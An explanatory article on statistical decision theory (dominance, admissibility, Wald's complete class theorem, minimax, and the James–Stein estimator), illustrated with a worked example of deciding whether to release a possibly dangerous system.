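# Admissibility and dominance reasoning for choosing safety policies under uncertainty

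## What it means for one safety policy to dominate another

In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is never worse, however the unknown facts turn out, and better in at least one case. An option is admissible if no available alternative dominates it. Dominance reasoning means discarding the dominated options before doing anything else. This is appealing for safety decisions because it doesn't require people to agree on how probable the danger is, which they often dispute, but it may rule out very few options.

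The standard mathematical version comes from Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which treats a statistical procedure as a plan of action and judges it by its average loss. In one of Wald's examples, a buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured units without knowing what share is defective. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the buyer inspects a sample and decides from that. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, describe Wald's method in three steps: list the states of the world that seem possible, eliminate the dominated plans, then choose among the remaining plans by some further criterion. They call the second step uncontroversial but find no consensus on how to carry out the third.

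### A release decision

Suppose people must decide whether to release a system without knowing whether it is safe or dangerous. These two possibilities are the *states*. Before deciding, they run a test that raises an alarm with probability 0.1 if the system is safe and 0.8 if it is dangerous. Each decision has a *loss* in each state, measured in arbitrary units. The loss is 100 for releasing a dangerous system, 10 for holding back a safe one, and 0 for releasing a safe system or holding back a dangerous one.

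A *policy*, or *rule*, specifies what to do for each possible observation. With two possible test results and two possible actions, there are four policies: always release, always hold, hold on alarm (and release otherwise), and hold on no alarm (and release otherwise). The last policy releases when the alarm sounds, as someone might do by mistake if the alarm were wired backwards, and any reasonable method of choosing should reject it.

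The *risk* of a rule is its average loss in a given state, over the possible test results. A rule therefore has one risk for each state and no overall score. If the system is safe, "hold on alarm" goes wrong only on a false alarm, so its risk is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the system is dangerous, it goes wrong when the test misses the danger, so its risk is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The risk of "hold on no alarm" is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the system is safe and 0.8 × 100 = 80 if it is dangerous. Wald's definition of risk also includes the cost of gathering observations, which is zero here.

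A fifth policy is a limited release, for example to a small group of users, regardless of the test result. Its assumed risks are 8 if the system is safe, because most of the benefit of a full release is lost, and 15 if it is dangerous, because the small group limits the damage.

| Rule | Risk if safe | Risk if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0 | 100 |
| Hold on alarm | 1 | 20 |
| Limited release | 8 | 15 |
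| Hold on no alarm | 9 | 80 |
| Always hold | 10 | 0 |

### Weak and strict dominance

"Hold on alarm" has a lower risk than "hold on no alarm" both when the system is safe (1 against 9) and when it is dangerous (20 against 80). A rule with lower risk in every state *strictly dominates* the other. *Weak dominance* allows ties in some states. If R(s, d) is the risk of rule d in state s, then d weakly dominates e when R(s, d) ≤ R(s, e) for every state s and R(s, d) < R(s, e) for at least one. "Dominance" alone means weak dominance, which is also what Wald meant by "uniformly better".

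Wald's own example of dominance compares two ways of reading the same nine measurements. The measurements scatter around an unknown true value with a known spread, and the experimenter wants to know whether the true value is below zero. One rule uses their mean and the other uses their median. When the true value is close to zero, Wald counts either answer as harmless, so the two rules have equal risk. Farther from zero, the mean leads to fewer mistakes. The experimenter can therefore prefer the mean without a view about where the true value lies.

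The verdict against "hold on no alarm" does not depend on the figures of 100 and 10. Manski and Tetenov prove that when there are only two actions, dominance depends only on the probability of taking the wrong action in each state. Those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2 for "hold on alarm", and 0.9 and 0.8 for "hold on no alarm". A regulator who sets the loss from a dangerous release at 10,000 and a developer who sets it at 50 must therefore agree on the verdict if they both accept the test's error rates.

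With that rule removed, no single rule dominates any of the four that remain. From the top of the table to the bottom, their risk if the system is safe rises (0, 1, 8, 10) while their risk if it is dangerous falls (100, 20, 15, 0), so switching between any two lowers the risk in one state but raises it in the other.

### Mixtures

No single rule dominates the limited release, but a mixture of rules does. A *mixture* is a policy that chooses among others at random with fixed probabilities. One mixture follows "hold on alarm" if a fair coin lands heads and "always hold" if it lands tails. Its risk is the average of theirs, which is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 if the system is safe and (20 + 0)/2 = 10 if it is dangerous. The limited release has risks of 8 and 15, so the mixture strictly dominates it.

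A biased coin also works, as long as the probability of following "hold on alarm" is between 2/9 and 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the risks are 3.25 and 15, so the mixture ties with the limited release in the dangerous state and dominates it only weakly. In the lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory*, Rougier (2017) draws the same situation as a diagram. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks, and the mixtures of two rules fill the straight line between their points. A third rule can lie beyond that line, with higher risks than some mixture in both states, even though neither of the two original rules beats it in both.

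A policy is *admissible* if no available policy dominates it, including mixtures where they are allowed. An authority that could never defend deciding a release by coin toss cannot use the mixture, so for that authority the limited release stays admissible. The comparison is also uncomfortable because the mixture is better only on average over the toss. If the coin comes up heads, the decision-makers follow "hold on alarm", whose risk in the dangerous state is 20, compared with 15 for the limited release.

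This verdict is also more fragile than the one against "hold on no alarm". The limited release is a third action, so the result about error probabilities no longer applies and the sizes of the losses matter. Suppose the loss from fully releasing a dangerous system rises from 100 to 400, while the loss from a limited release stays at 15 because the small group caps the damage. "Hold on alarm" then has a risk of 80 if the system is dangerous. To match the limited release's risk of 8 if the system is safe, a mixture must follow "hold on alarm" with probability at least 2/9, which gives it a risk of about 17.8 or more if the system is dangerous. That exceeds the limited release's 15, so no mixture dominates the limited release any more.

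Rougier warns that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one. "Always hold" is admissible and, at the original prices, the limited release is not, yet switching from the limited release to "always hold" would make things worse if the system is safe. Knowing that a policy is inadmissible tells us that some other policy dominates it, but not which one.

### Choosing among the admissible rules

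With the original losses, three of the five rules are admissible: "always release", "hold on alarm" and "always hold". So is any mixture of "hold on alarm" with one of the other two. A mixture of "always release" and "always hold" is not admissible, because it ignores the test result. For example, tossing a fair coin between them gives risks of 5 and 50, while "hold on alarm" gives lower risks of 1 and 20.

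Admissibility is a weak requirement. "Always release" is admissible despite its loss of 100 in the dangerous state, because no other policy matches its zero loss in the safe one. A rule with the lowest risk in every state would settle the choice, but Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations where such a rule exists are "rare and uninteresting". Choosing among admissible policies therefore requires a further criterion, and three are in common use.

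One way to choose among policies is to weight the states by probability. A *prior* is a probability assignment over the states, made before observing anything, and a *Bayes rule* is a policy that minimises expected loss under some prior. (A Bayes rule is different from Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence.) If the prior probability of danger is 0.1, the expected loss of "hold on alarm" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, against 8.7 for the limited release, 9 for "always hold" and 10 for "always release". At a prior of 0.5, "always hold" has the lowest expected loss, at 5. "Hold on no alarm" is not a Bayes rule under any prior, because its risk is higher than that of "hold on alarm" in both states and therefore in any weighted average of them. A theorem of Wald's, derived in the next section, establishes a much closer connection between admissible rules and Bayes rules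 than this example shows.

Wald thought that in many problems a prior does not exist or is unknown to the person deciding. In those cases he regarded *maximin* as generally reasonable: choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. (Statisticians call this minimax when they count losses instead of benefits.) The worst cases of the five single rules are 100, 20, 15, 80 and 10, so maximin selects "always hold" among them. Randomizing between "hold on alarm", with probability 10/29, and "always hold" lowers the worst case to about 6.9. The risk is then the same in both states, and no policy has a lower worst case. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of course notes from Simon Fraser University, gives a similar example about commuting. Taking the car has a loss of 3 in rain and 5 in sun, while public transport has a loss of 5 in rain and 2 in sun. Either choice has a worst case of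 5, but choosing the car at random with probability 3/5 gives an average loss of 3.8 in either weather.

The statistician Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's work in 1951, objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases and proposed *minimax regret*. A policy's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best policy for that state, and the criterion selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that when the choice is between two actions, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one times the size of the resulting loss. The entries for "hold on alarm", 0.1 × 10 and 0.2 × 100, are calculated this way.

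Maximin and minimax regret must agree in this table. The lowest available risk is 0 in both states (from "always release" in the safe state and "always hold" in the dangerous state), so every regret equals the corresponding risk. The same is true in Wald's set-up, where a correct decision has a loss of zero by definition. The two rules no longer agree if a dangerous system does 30 worth of harm before anyone decides anything, which adds 30 to every figure in the "dangerous" column. The regrets and dominance verdicts stay the same, and minimax regret still selects the mixture with probability 10/29. But the worst case is now always in the dangerous state, so maximin goes back to "always hold", which has the lowest risk in that column.

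### What the comparison does without, and what it needs

The dominance verdicts don't require a probability that the system is dangerous, but they do rely on the test's alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.8, so anyone who doubts those rates can doubt the verdicts.

Dominance also doesn't require a common scale for losses in different states, unlike prior-weighted averages, maximin and minimax regret. It compares risks only within each state, so the decision-makers could measure losses in lives in the "dangerous" state and in money in the "safe" state and reach the same verdicts. Dominance does need a loss for every action in every state, so where a single state involves both lives and money, someone still has to combine them.

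The list of states also has to be complete. If we add a third state in which the system is dangerous but the test rarely detects it, with an alarm probability of only 0.05, "hold on alarm" has a risk of 95 in that state and "hold on no alarm" a risk of 5. "Hold on alarm" therefore no longer dominates "hold on no alarm". As Dominitz and Manski point out, leaving out a realistic state makes some options look dominated when they are not. Including unrealistic states keeps options that should be eliminated. The mathematics can't determine which states to include, so the people deciding have to draw up the list from evidence and argument about the particular system.

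Finally, the choice must not influence which state obtains. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* defines states as contingencies beyond the agent's control. If releasing a system made it more likely to become dangerous, comparing the two columns one at a time would miss that effect. This problem comes up again with nuclear disarmament. Dominance reasoning can also run into difficulty when the choice only provides evidence about the state, without causing it. In a case the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, dominance recommends one act and maximising expected utility appears to recommend another.

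## Testing a system before release: why surviving rules are Bayes rules

Each of the three single rules that are admissible in the release decision is also a Bayes rule, because it has the lowest expected loss at some prior probability of danger. More generally, when there are finitely many states and finitely many single rules to mix, the admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for priors that give every state a positive probability.

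### The probabilities at which each rule is best

Let p be the prior probability that the system is dangerous. The expected loss of a rule is (1 − p) times its risk if the system is safe, plus p times its risk if the system is dangerous.

| Rule | Expected loss | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 100p | below 1/81 (about 1.2%) |
| Hold on alarm | 1 + 19p | between 1/81 and 9/29 (about 31%) |
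| Always hold | 10 − 10p | above 9/29 |
| Limited release | 8 + 7p | never |
| Hold on no alarm | 9 + 71p | never |

The boundaries are the values of p at which two rules have equal expected loss. "Always release" ties with "hold on alarm" when 100p = 1 + 19p, so p = 1/81. "Hold on alarm" ties with "always hold" when 1 + 19p = 10 − 10p, so p = 9/29. When two rules tie for best, every mixture of them is also best. The admissible mixtures of "always release" and "hold on alarm" are Bayes rules exactly when p = 1/81, and those of "hold on alarm" and "always hold" exactly when p = 9/29.

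The limited release has a lower expected loss than "hold on alarm" only if p is above 7/12, or about 58%. It has a lower expected loss than "always hold" only if p is below 2/17, or about 12%, so no value of p gives it a lower expected loss than both.

Bayes' theorem gives the same boundaries. Rougier proves that a Bayes rule can be built one observation at a time, by updating the prior on each possible test result and taking the action with the lowest expected loss. The loss from releasing a dangerous system is ten times the loss from holding back a safe one, so a full release beats holding only while the odds of danger are below 1 to 10. An alarm is eight times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one (0.8 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of danger by eight. Prior odds of 1 to 80, a probability of 1/81, therefore rise to 1 to 10. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9,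 or 2/9, so prior odds of 9 to 20, a probability of 9/29, fall to 1 to 10. The test is worth running only when the prior probability is between these two boundaries, because outside them its result doesn't change the decision.

The middle range is wide enough that a person who puts the chance of danger at 2% and one who puts it at 30% should both follow "hold on alarm", so they can act together without settling their disagreement.

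### From an admissible rule to a prior

Rougier's diagram shows rules as points. Here, the horizontal axis is a rule's risk if the system is safe, and the vertical axis is its risk if the system is dangerous. Mixtures of the rules fill in the *convex hull* of these points, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. The hull is a parallelogram with the limited release inside it and the other four rules at its corners. Better rules lie below and to the left.

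All points with the same expected loss c at a given prior lie on the line (1 − p)x + py = c, which falls from left to right with steepness (1 − p)/p. As c increases, the line moves up from below the shape and first touches it at the Bayes rule for that prior. A small p gives a steep line, which touches at "always release", and a large p gives a shallow one, which touches at "always hold". The edge between "always release" and "hold on alarm" has steepness 80, which corresponds to p = 1/81. The edge between "hold on alarm" and "always hold" has steepness 20/9, which corresponds to p = 9/29.

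Finding a prior for a given admissible rule is harder than this construction, which starts with a prior and finds a rule. *Complete Class*, a LessWrong forum post by abramdemski (2018), finds the prior using a separating line, and the argument works for any finite number of states k.

Each rule is now a list of k risks. Let r be the list for an admissible rule, let S be the convex hull of all the available lists, and let Q be the set of all lists, available or not, that are lower than r in every state. S and Q have no point in common, because a rule in both would strictly dominate r. Both sets are convex, and a standard theorem of geometry guarantees that a flat surface separates any two convex sets that don't overlap. (The surface is a line when k = 2 and a plane when k = 3.) In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, not all zero, and a number c such that

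w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ ≤ c for every q in Q,

w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ ≥ c for every s in S.

None of the weights can be negative, because Q contains lists whose entry for any chosen state is as far below zero as we like, and a negative weight on that state would make the weighted sum exceed c. Dividing the weights by their total therefore turns them into a prior. Since Q also contains lists as close to r as we like, the weighted sum for r is at most c. No available rule has a weighted sum below c, so r minimises expected loss under this prior.

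For "hold on alarm", Q is the region below and to the left of the point (1, 20). Every line through that point with steepness between 20/9 and 80 separates Q from the parallelogram, so the proof yields the same range of priors as before, from 1/81 to 9/29.

The prior given by the separating surface may assign some state zero probability. For "always release", a vertical line works and corresponds to p = 0, but so does a slightly tilted line through the same point, which gives danger a small positive probability. Such a tilt is always possible when S comes from finitely many single rules. Among the mixtures that do at least as well as r in every state, some mixture has the largest total improvement over r, summed across the states. If r is admissible, that total is zero. Finding it is a linear programme, and by duality it equals the minimum of a second problem, which chooses a weight of at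 least 1 for every state. Because this minimum is zero, no available rule has a lower weighted sum than r under the minimising weights. Dividing these weights by their total, as before, gives a prior with no zeros.

### From a prior to an admissible rule

Conversely, a Bayes rule d is admissible if its prior gives every state positive probability. If some rule e dominated d, the risk of e would never be higher than that of d and would be lower in at least one state. Because that state has positive probability, e would have a lower expected loss than d under the prior, which contradicts the assumption that d is a Bayes rule.

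This argument fails if one of the states has probability zero. Suppose the developer has a sixth policy, which is to hold the system back and destroy it whatever the test result. Its risk is 0 if the system is dangerous and, we assume, 25 if it is safe, because the developer loses the work as well as the benefits of release. "Always hold" dominates it, with a risk of 0 if the system is dangerous and 10 if it is safe. Yet if p = 1, so that the system is certain to be dangerous, both policies have an expected loss of 0 and both are Bayes rules. A developer certain of the danger therefore has no reason to prefer keeping the system to destroying it, though even a one-in-a-million chance that it is safe would provide one.

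If a prior gives some states zero probability, its best rule is still admissible when that rule is unique. More generally, Wald observed that if all the Bayes rules for a prior have the same risk as one another in each state, they are admissible whatever the prior. In the original table, "always hold" is the only best rule at p = 1, so it is admissible. Wald wrote in 1950 that nobody had yet thoroughly investigated when Bayes rules are admissible. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

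### What Wald proved

The original result differs slightly from the finite theorem above. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) considered the class of Bayes rules for all possible priors. He showed that, "under some weak conditions", for any rule outside this class, some rule inside it does at least as well in every state. Statisticians call a class with this property *essentially complete*. In a *complete* class, the rule inside must also do better in at least one state, so it dominates the rule outside. Wald credited the statistician E. L. Lehmann with the idea of a complete class and the first result about one, for a special case of hypothesis testing.

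Wald spent the next few years relaxing the conditions. In 1949 he called several assumptions of an earlier paper unnecessarily restrictive and obtained its main results from considerably weaker ones. The finite case in his 1950 book requires finitely many states and final decisions and a single round with a fixed number of observations, and it allows randomized rules. Under those conditions the Bayes rules form a complete class. The book also covers infinitely many states, under extra assumptions such as bounded losses, but the link between admissible rules and Bayes rules is weaker there.

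Completeness rules out an endless chain of improvements in which a bad rule is dominated only by other bad rules. Wald gave an example of such a chain, with a single state and infinitely many options whose losses are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each option dominates the one before it, so none is admissible, and discarding dominated options leaves nothing to choose.

Wald's proof also shows how to improve on a rule that is not a Bayes rule. We subtract that rule's risk in each state from every rule's risk in the same state, then choose the rule whose worst adjusted risk is lowest. The original rule's adjusted risk is zero in every state, so the new rule's worst adjusted risk is at most zero, and it does at least as well as the original in every state. The new rule is also a Bayes rule, because rules that minimise the worst case are Bayes rules under Wald's conditions. The original is not, so their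 risks must differ in at least one state, and the new rule dominates the original.

Relative to the limited release, "hold on alarm" has adjusted risks of 1 − 8 = −7 if the system is safe and 20 − 15 = 5 if it is dangerous, and "always hold" has adjusted risks of 2 and −15. Following "hold on alarm" with probability 17/29 and "always hold" otherwise makes the two adjusted risks equal, at about −3.3. This mixture has a risk of about 4.7 if the system is safe and 11.7 if it is dangerous, compared with 8 and 15 for the limited release. Of all the mixtures that dominate the limited release, it has the largest guaranteed improvement.

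The theorem can eliminate many policies when the test is informative and its error rates are known. Wald showed that, with two states and two actions, the Bayes rules are those that compare a likelihood ratio with a threshold. Under these rules, a developer holds the system if the result is sufficiently more probable from a dangerous system than from a safe one, and otherwise releases it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already proved that such rules are admissible, and Wald's theorem shows that no others are needed. If the release test reports a score from 1 to 10 instead of sounding an alarm, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign "hold" or "release" to the scores. If each score has a different likelihood ratio, only 11 of these are admissible, one for each place to put the threshold.

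### The same result in game theory

A player in a game is uncertain about what the other players will do. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) asked what one can infer about the outcome from the players' rationality and the information they have. A lemma in that paper shows that, in two-player games with finitely many strategies and players who maximise expected utility, a mixture strictly dominates a strategy exactly when that strategy is not a best reply to any belief (a probability assignment over the opponent's choices).

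Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls this result the Wald-Pearce Lemma and notes that Pearce rediscovered what statisticians had known since the 1940s. In Battigalli's example, the opponent plays left or right. Action a yields 4 against left and 1 against right, action b yields 1 and 4, and action c yields 2 against either. Action c is never a best reply, though it may look like a reasonable compromise, because a does better if the probability of right is at most one half and b does better if it is at least one half. An even mixture of a and b yields 2.5 on average against either choice, which is more than c yields.

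Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, reports that Pearce proved the lemma by treating it as a zero-sum game. Battigalli's proof follows the same route, using a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann, and the limited release shows how it works. One can measure how bad the limited release is in two ways:

- Choose the prior most favourable to it, and find how much expected loss it still adds compared with the best policy. The most favourable prior is 9/29, where the limited release has an expected loss of about 10.2 and the best policy about 6.9. The difference is about 3.3, and moving the prior in either direction makes it larger.
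- Choose the mixture with the largest guaranteed saving over it, whichever state obtains. This is the mixture from Wald's construction, which also saves about 3.3.

Von Neumann's theorem implies that the two numbers are always equal. If they are positive, some mixture beats the rule in every state, and no prior makes the rule best. If they are zero, no mixture beats the rule in every state, and at least one prior makes it best.

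The lemma is about strict dominance, and the separating-line proof already contains it, since Q included only lists that beat r in *every* state. Weak dominance requires a stricter condition on beliefs. A strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best reply to some *full-support* belief, one that gives every choice of the opponent a positive probability. Another action in Battigalli's example, e, has a payoff of 4 against left and 0 against right. It is a best reply for a player certain that the opponent will play left, so no mixture strictly dominates it. But action a has the same payoff against left and a higher one against right, so a weakly dominates e. Asheim and Dufwenberg make the same point about rationalizable strategies, which survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies but may still be weakly dominated. In the release decision, destroying the system corresponds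 to e.

The two versions also differ when there are infinitely many actions. Zimper extends the strict version to *compact* strategy sets, such as the set of all numbers from 0 to 1. A counterexample by jessicata, a commenter on abramdemski's post, shows that the weak version does not extend to these sets. A forecaster states a probability f that a coin will land heads, and the loss is f² if it lands tails and (1 − f)² if it lands heads. Forecasting f = 0 is admissible because any other forecast has a higher loss if the coin lands tails. But if the prior probability of heads is h, the best forecast is f = h, so f = 0 is best only if h = 0. After this exchange, abramdemski revised the post to claim only that an admissible rule is best under *some* prior. The linear-programming argument shows that the original, stronger claim was correct for finitely many actions, states and observations.

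### Does the theorem oblige anyone to hold a prior?

Some people treat the complete class theorem as a reason to be a Bayesian. abramdemski compares it with the better-known "Dutch book" argument, which shows that a person with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That loss occurs in a hypothetical betting game, so someone might reply that they don't intend to bet. The complete class theorem applies to the decision at hand. Anyone whose policy is not a Bayes rule could switch to one that does at least as well in every state and better in some.

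That is a good reason to reject the limited release, but it doesn't show that people must form a prior before choosing. In the comments, jessicata objected that the theorem shows how to *rationalise* a choice after the fact, not how anyone must arrive at it, and abramdemski basically agreed. Wald didn't conclude that people must start from a prior either. He doubted that one always exists, and he discussed Bayes rules mainly because they helped him prove his results.

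The prior implied by a maximin choice may have little to do with belief. In the release decision, maximin selects a mixture that uses "hold on alarm" with probability 10/29, which is a Bayes rule at p = 9/29. A maximin decision-maker therefore acts as if the probability of danger were 31%. Wald called such a prior *least favourable*, because the lowest expected loss that any policy can achieve is highest there. If all the losses in the safe state were four times as large, perhaps because the system turned out to be more useful than people thought, maximin would select "hold on alarm" with probability 5/7, and the implied probability of danger would rise to 9/14, or 64%. The implied prior would rise only because the losses had changed, without any new evidence about whether the system is dangerous.

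The weights in the proof are not necessarily probabilities. If one column of losses were in lives and the other in money, the weights would combine a probability with an exchange rate between the two. abramdemski replaces the states with people, and the risks with how badly each person fares under a collective decision. The same geometric argument then shows that if no one can be made better off without harming someone else, the decision maximises a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The weights now measure how much each person counts. This result is close to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi used to defend utilitarianism.

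Another problem with using the theorem as a foundation for probability is that its usual form already assumes some probabilities, the test's error rates. abramdemski proposes to remove them by making the test result part of the state. The release decision would then have four states: safe with an alarm, safe without one, dangerous with an alarm and dangerous without one. The theorem still holds, but it discards much less. When the system is safe and the alarm sounds, "hold on no alarm" now loses nothing and "hold on alarm" loses 10, so "hold on alarm" no longer dominates. All five rules become admissible. "Hold on no alarm" is a Bayes rule for someone who believes the alarm is wired backwards, and without agreed error rates the theorem cannot exclude that belief.

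The theorem also does not identify the right prior among those that remain. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a blog post, gives the example of someone who is 99.9999% sure that a coin is fair, and whose best rule is therefore to declare it fair whatever the data. Likewise, a developer who puts the probability of danger at 0.1% should release whatever the test shows, since "always release" then has an expected loss of 0.1, against about 1.02 for "hold on alarm". If the true probability is much higher, the developer has made a serious mistake, even though no other rule dominates "always release".

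The theorem is still useful for checking a policy against the beliefs of the people who propose it. "Always release" is admissible, but at these losses it minimizes expected loss only if the probability of danger is at most about 1.2%. A developer who puts that probability at 5% and still proposes "always release" contradicts their own estimate, because the policy's expected loss is 5, compared with 1.95 for "hold on alarm".

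### Jaynes's objection

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the search for admissible rules was misguided. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he objected that admissibility takes no account of prior information, so an inadmissible decision can be far better than an admissible one. He argued that ignoring strong prior information in medical safety could endanger lives and amount to criminal negligence. He also disliked the word "admissible", which makes a technical condition sound like an endorsement.

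The release decision supports his point. If earlier evidence puts the probability of danger at 10%, the expected loss is 8.7 for the inadmissible limited release and 10 for the admissible "always release". At 50%, the figures are 11.5 and 50. A regulator who chose "always release" over the limited release because only the former is admissible would increase the expected loss in both cases.

But "hold on alarm" is still better than the limited release at 10%, with an expected loss of only 2.9. In a finite problem, every inadmissible rule is dominated by an admissible one, which has a lower expected loss under every prior that gives each state a positive probability. The mixture from Wald's construction, for example, has an expected loss of about 5.4 at 10%. That is 3.3 lower than the limited release's, and the difference is the same at every other probability. People with good prior information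 therefore lose nothing by discarding the inadmissible rules first, as long as they then use that information to choose among the rest. Failing to use it is the negligence that Jaynes described.

The reply holds even for an authority that refuses to randomize. The limited release stays admissible for that authority, but at every probability of danger some single rule has a lower expected loss. Battigalli's slides show that a mixture is best under a given belief only if every action in it is also best, so a decision-maker with a prior can always pick a single rule. Refusing to randomize keeps the limited release from being ruled out only for someone who has no prior and relies on dominance alone.

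In practice, people can't switch to a better rule unless they know what it is. According to Rougier, statisticians sometimes keep using a rule that is or may be inadmissible, on the grounds that they haven't identified one that dominates it. With two states and five rules, finding a dominating rule takes a few lines of arithmetic. But for a real safety policy, where nobody has listed all the alternatives or measured their risks, the same defence may be reasonable.

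## Estimating several hazards at once: where the link to Bayes rules weakens

Admissible rules and Bayes rules match so closely in the release decision because it has finitely many states. Many decisions have infinitely many states because the unknown fact is a quantity. Suppose an agency wants to estimate how far each of k unrelated hazards, such as pollutants at different sites, is above or below its normal level. The state is the list of true values, θ₁, …, θₖ. The agency measures each hazard once, and the measurement Xᵢ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on θᵢ with a variance of 1. The loss is the *total squared error*, which is the sum of the squared errors of the k estimates.

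The obvious rule is to report every measurement unchanged. Each report then has an average squared error of 1, so the risk is k in every state.

With one hazard, this rule is admissible. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, credit the proof to 1951 work by Blyth and by Lehmann and Hodges. Other rules do better in some states. For example, reporting half the measurement has a lower risk if the true value is between about −1.7 and 1.7, but a higher risk everywhere else. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that the obvious rule is inadmissible with three or more hazards, even if the hazards are unrelated, because some other rule has a lower total risk in every state.

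### The James–Stein rule

In 1961 Stein and a student, Willard James, published a simple rule of this kind. Let S be the sum of the squared measurements, X₁² + … + Xₖ². The estimate of θᵢ is

(1 − (k − 2)/S) Xᵢ.

The factor in brackets is the same for every hazard and usually lies between 0 and 1, so the rule shrinks all the measurements towards zero. It shrinks them more when they are small as a group. Its risk is

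k − (k − 2)² E[1/S],

where E[1/S] is the average of 1/S over the measurements that might occur. With three or more hazards the subtracted term is positive in every state, so the James–Stein rule dominates the obvious one.

Shrinking with a constant c in place of the rule's k − 2 changes the risk by (c² − 2c(k − 2)) E[1/S]. This follows from an identity for normal distributions, which the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses in its short proof. The change is negative only if 0 < c < 2(k − 2), which is possible only when k is at least three. The reduction is largest at c = k − 2.

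If ten hazards all have a true value of zero, E[1/S] is 1/8 and the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2, compared with 10 for the obvious rule. The reduction is smaller when the true values are not all zero. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives an upper bound on the risk. The bound is about 6.4 if all ten true values are 1 and about 9.3 if they are all 3.

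The rule works because noise spreads the measurements out. On average, S exceeds the sum of the squared true values by k, and shrinking removes some of the excess. It works even when the hazards are unrelated. The agency can shrink towards any guess it fixes in advance, not just zero, and a better guess reduces the expected error more. With four or more hazards, it can shrink towards the average of its own measurements, with k − 3 replacing k − 2.

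### Batting averages and infection rates

Efron and Morris tested the last version on 18 major-league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because an extreme case should be hard for the rule. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 attempts on either of two dates. They rescaled the averages so that each had a variance close to 1, then shrank each one 79% of the way towards the group average. The shrunken estimates had a total squared error of 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the unadjusted averages, and were closer for 15 of the 18 players.

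That is one sample from one season, and professional players have fairly similar abilities, which is when shrinking helps most. The example also isn't strictly a case of dominance, because batting averages are not normally distributed. If one player always got a hit and the other 17 never did, the unadjusted averages would be exactly right and shrinking would add error.

The same paper applies a related method to a real hazard, the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis, using blood samples from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. Sample sizes differed between cities, so the method shrinks the noisiest figures most. The city with the highest raw figure had 29% more infections than its residents' ages would predict, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and the method reduced this excess to 3.5%. The next city had 21% more, with a standard error of 4 points, and the method reduced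 its excess to 19%. A health ministry with enough money for one city would therefore choose a different city after the adjustment.

### Adding up errors on different hazards

The James–Stein rule dominates only if a smaller error on one hazard can make up for a larger error on another. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports 1,000 simulations with ten quantities, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. The rule reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 on average and improved the estimates of the first nine, but the error on the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04. If these were hazards, the tenth would be the most serious, and the rule would pull its estimate down towards those of the milder hazards.

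If the agency weights an error on the tenth hazard more than about three times as heavily as an error on any other, the unadjusted measurements have the lower total loss in this simulation, so the James–Stein rule no longer dominates them. But unequal weights alone do not make the obvious rule admissible again. Vassend and colleagues cite the statistician Lawrence Brown's result that Stein's conclusion holds for a surprisingly wide range of weights, so a different rule may dominate it instead.

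If the agency accepts a new rule only when it does at least as well on every hazard separately, no rule dominates the obvious one of estimating each hazard by its own measurement. The other nine measurements carry no information about the tenth hazard, so using them to adjust its estimate is like using a randomised rule for one hazard. No rule, randomised or not, dominates the plain measurement when there is only one hazard to estimate.

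Whether to add up the errors depends on what the estimates are for. Vassend and colleagues conclude that two people with the same evidence can reasonably report different numbers if one wants a low total error and the other wants each individual estimate to be good. An agency dividing one budget among many sites has some reason to care about the total, but people living near one site don't benefit from better estimates at the others.

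The error on an outlying case also tends to go in one direction. Another textbook chapter, *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, describes 1,000 simulated seasons based on a version of the baseball data with 90 attempts per player. All the shrunken estimates for Clemente were below his true average. The chapter notes that the stakes would be higher if the 18 numbers were the efficacies of new cancer drugs.

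A compromise is to limit how far the rule may move any single estimate. Efron and Morris calculated that full shrinkage of 18 quantities can raise the average squared error on one of them to as much as 4.60, compared with 1 for the plain measurement. One such limit lowers that maximum to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the overall reduction in error. In the baseball test, this limit raised Clemente's estimate from 0.290 to 0.351, and his average for the rest of the season was 0.346.

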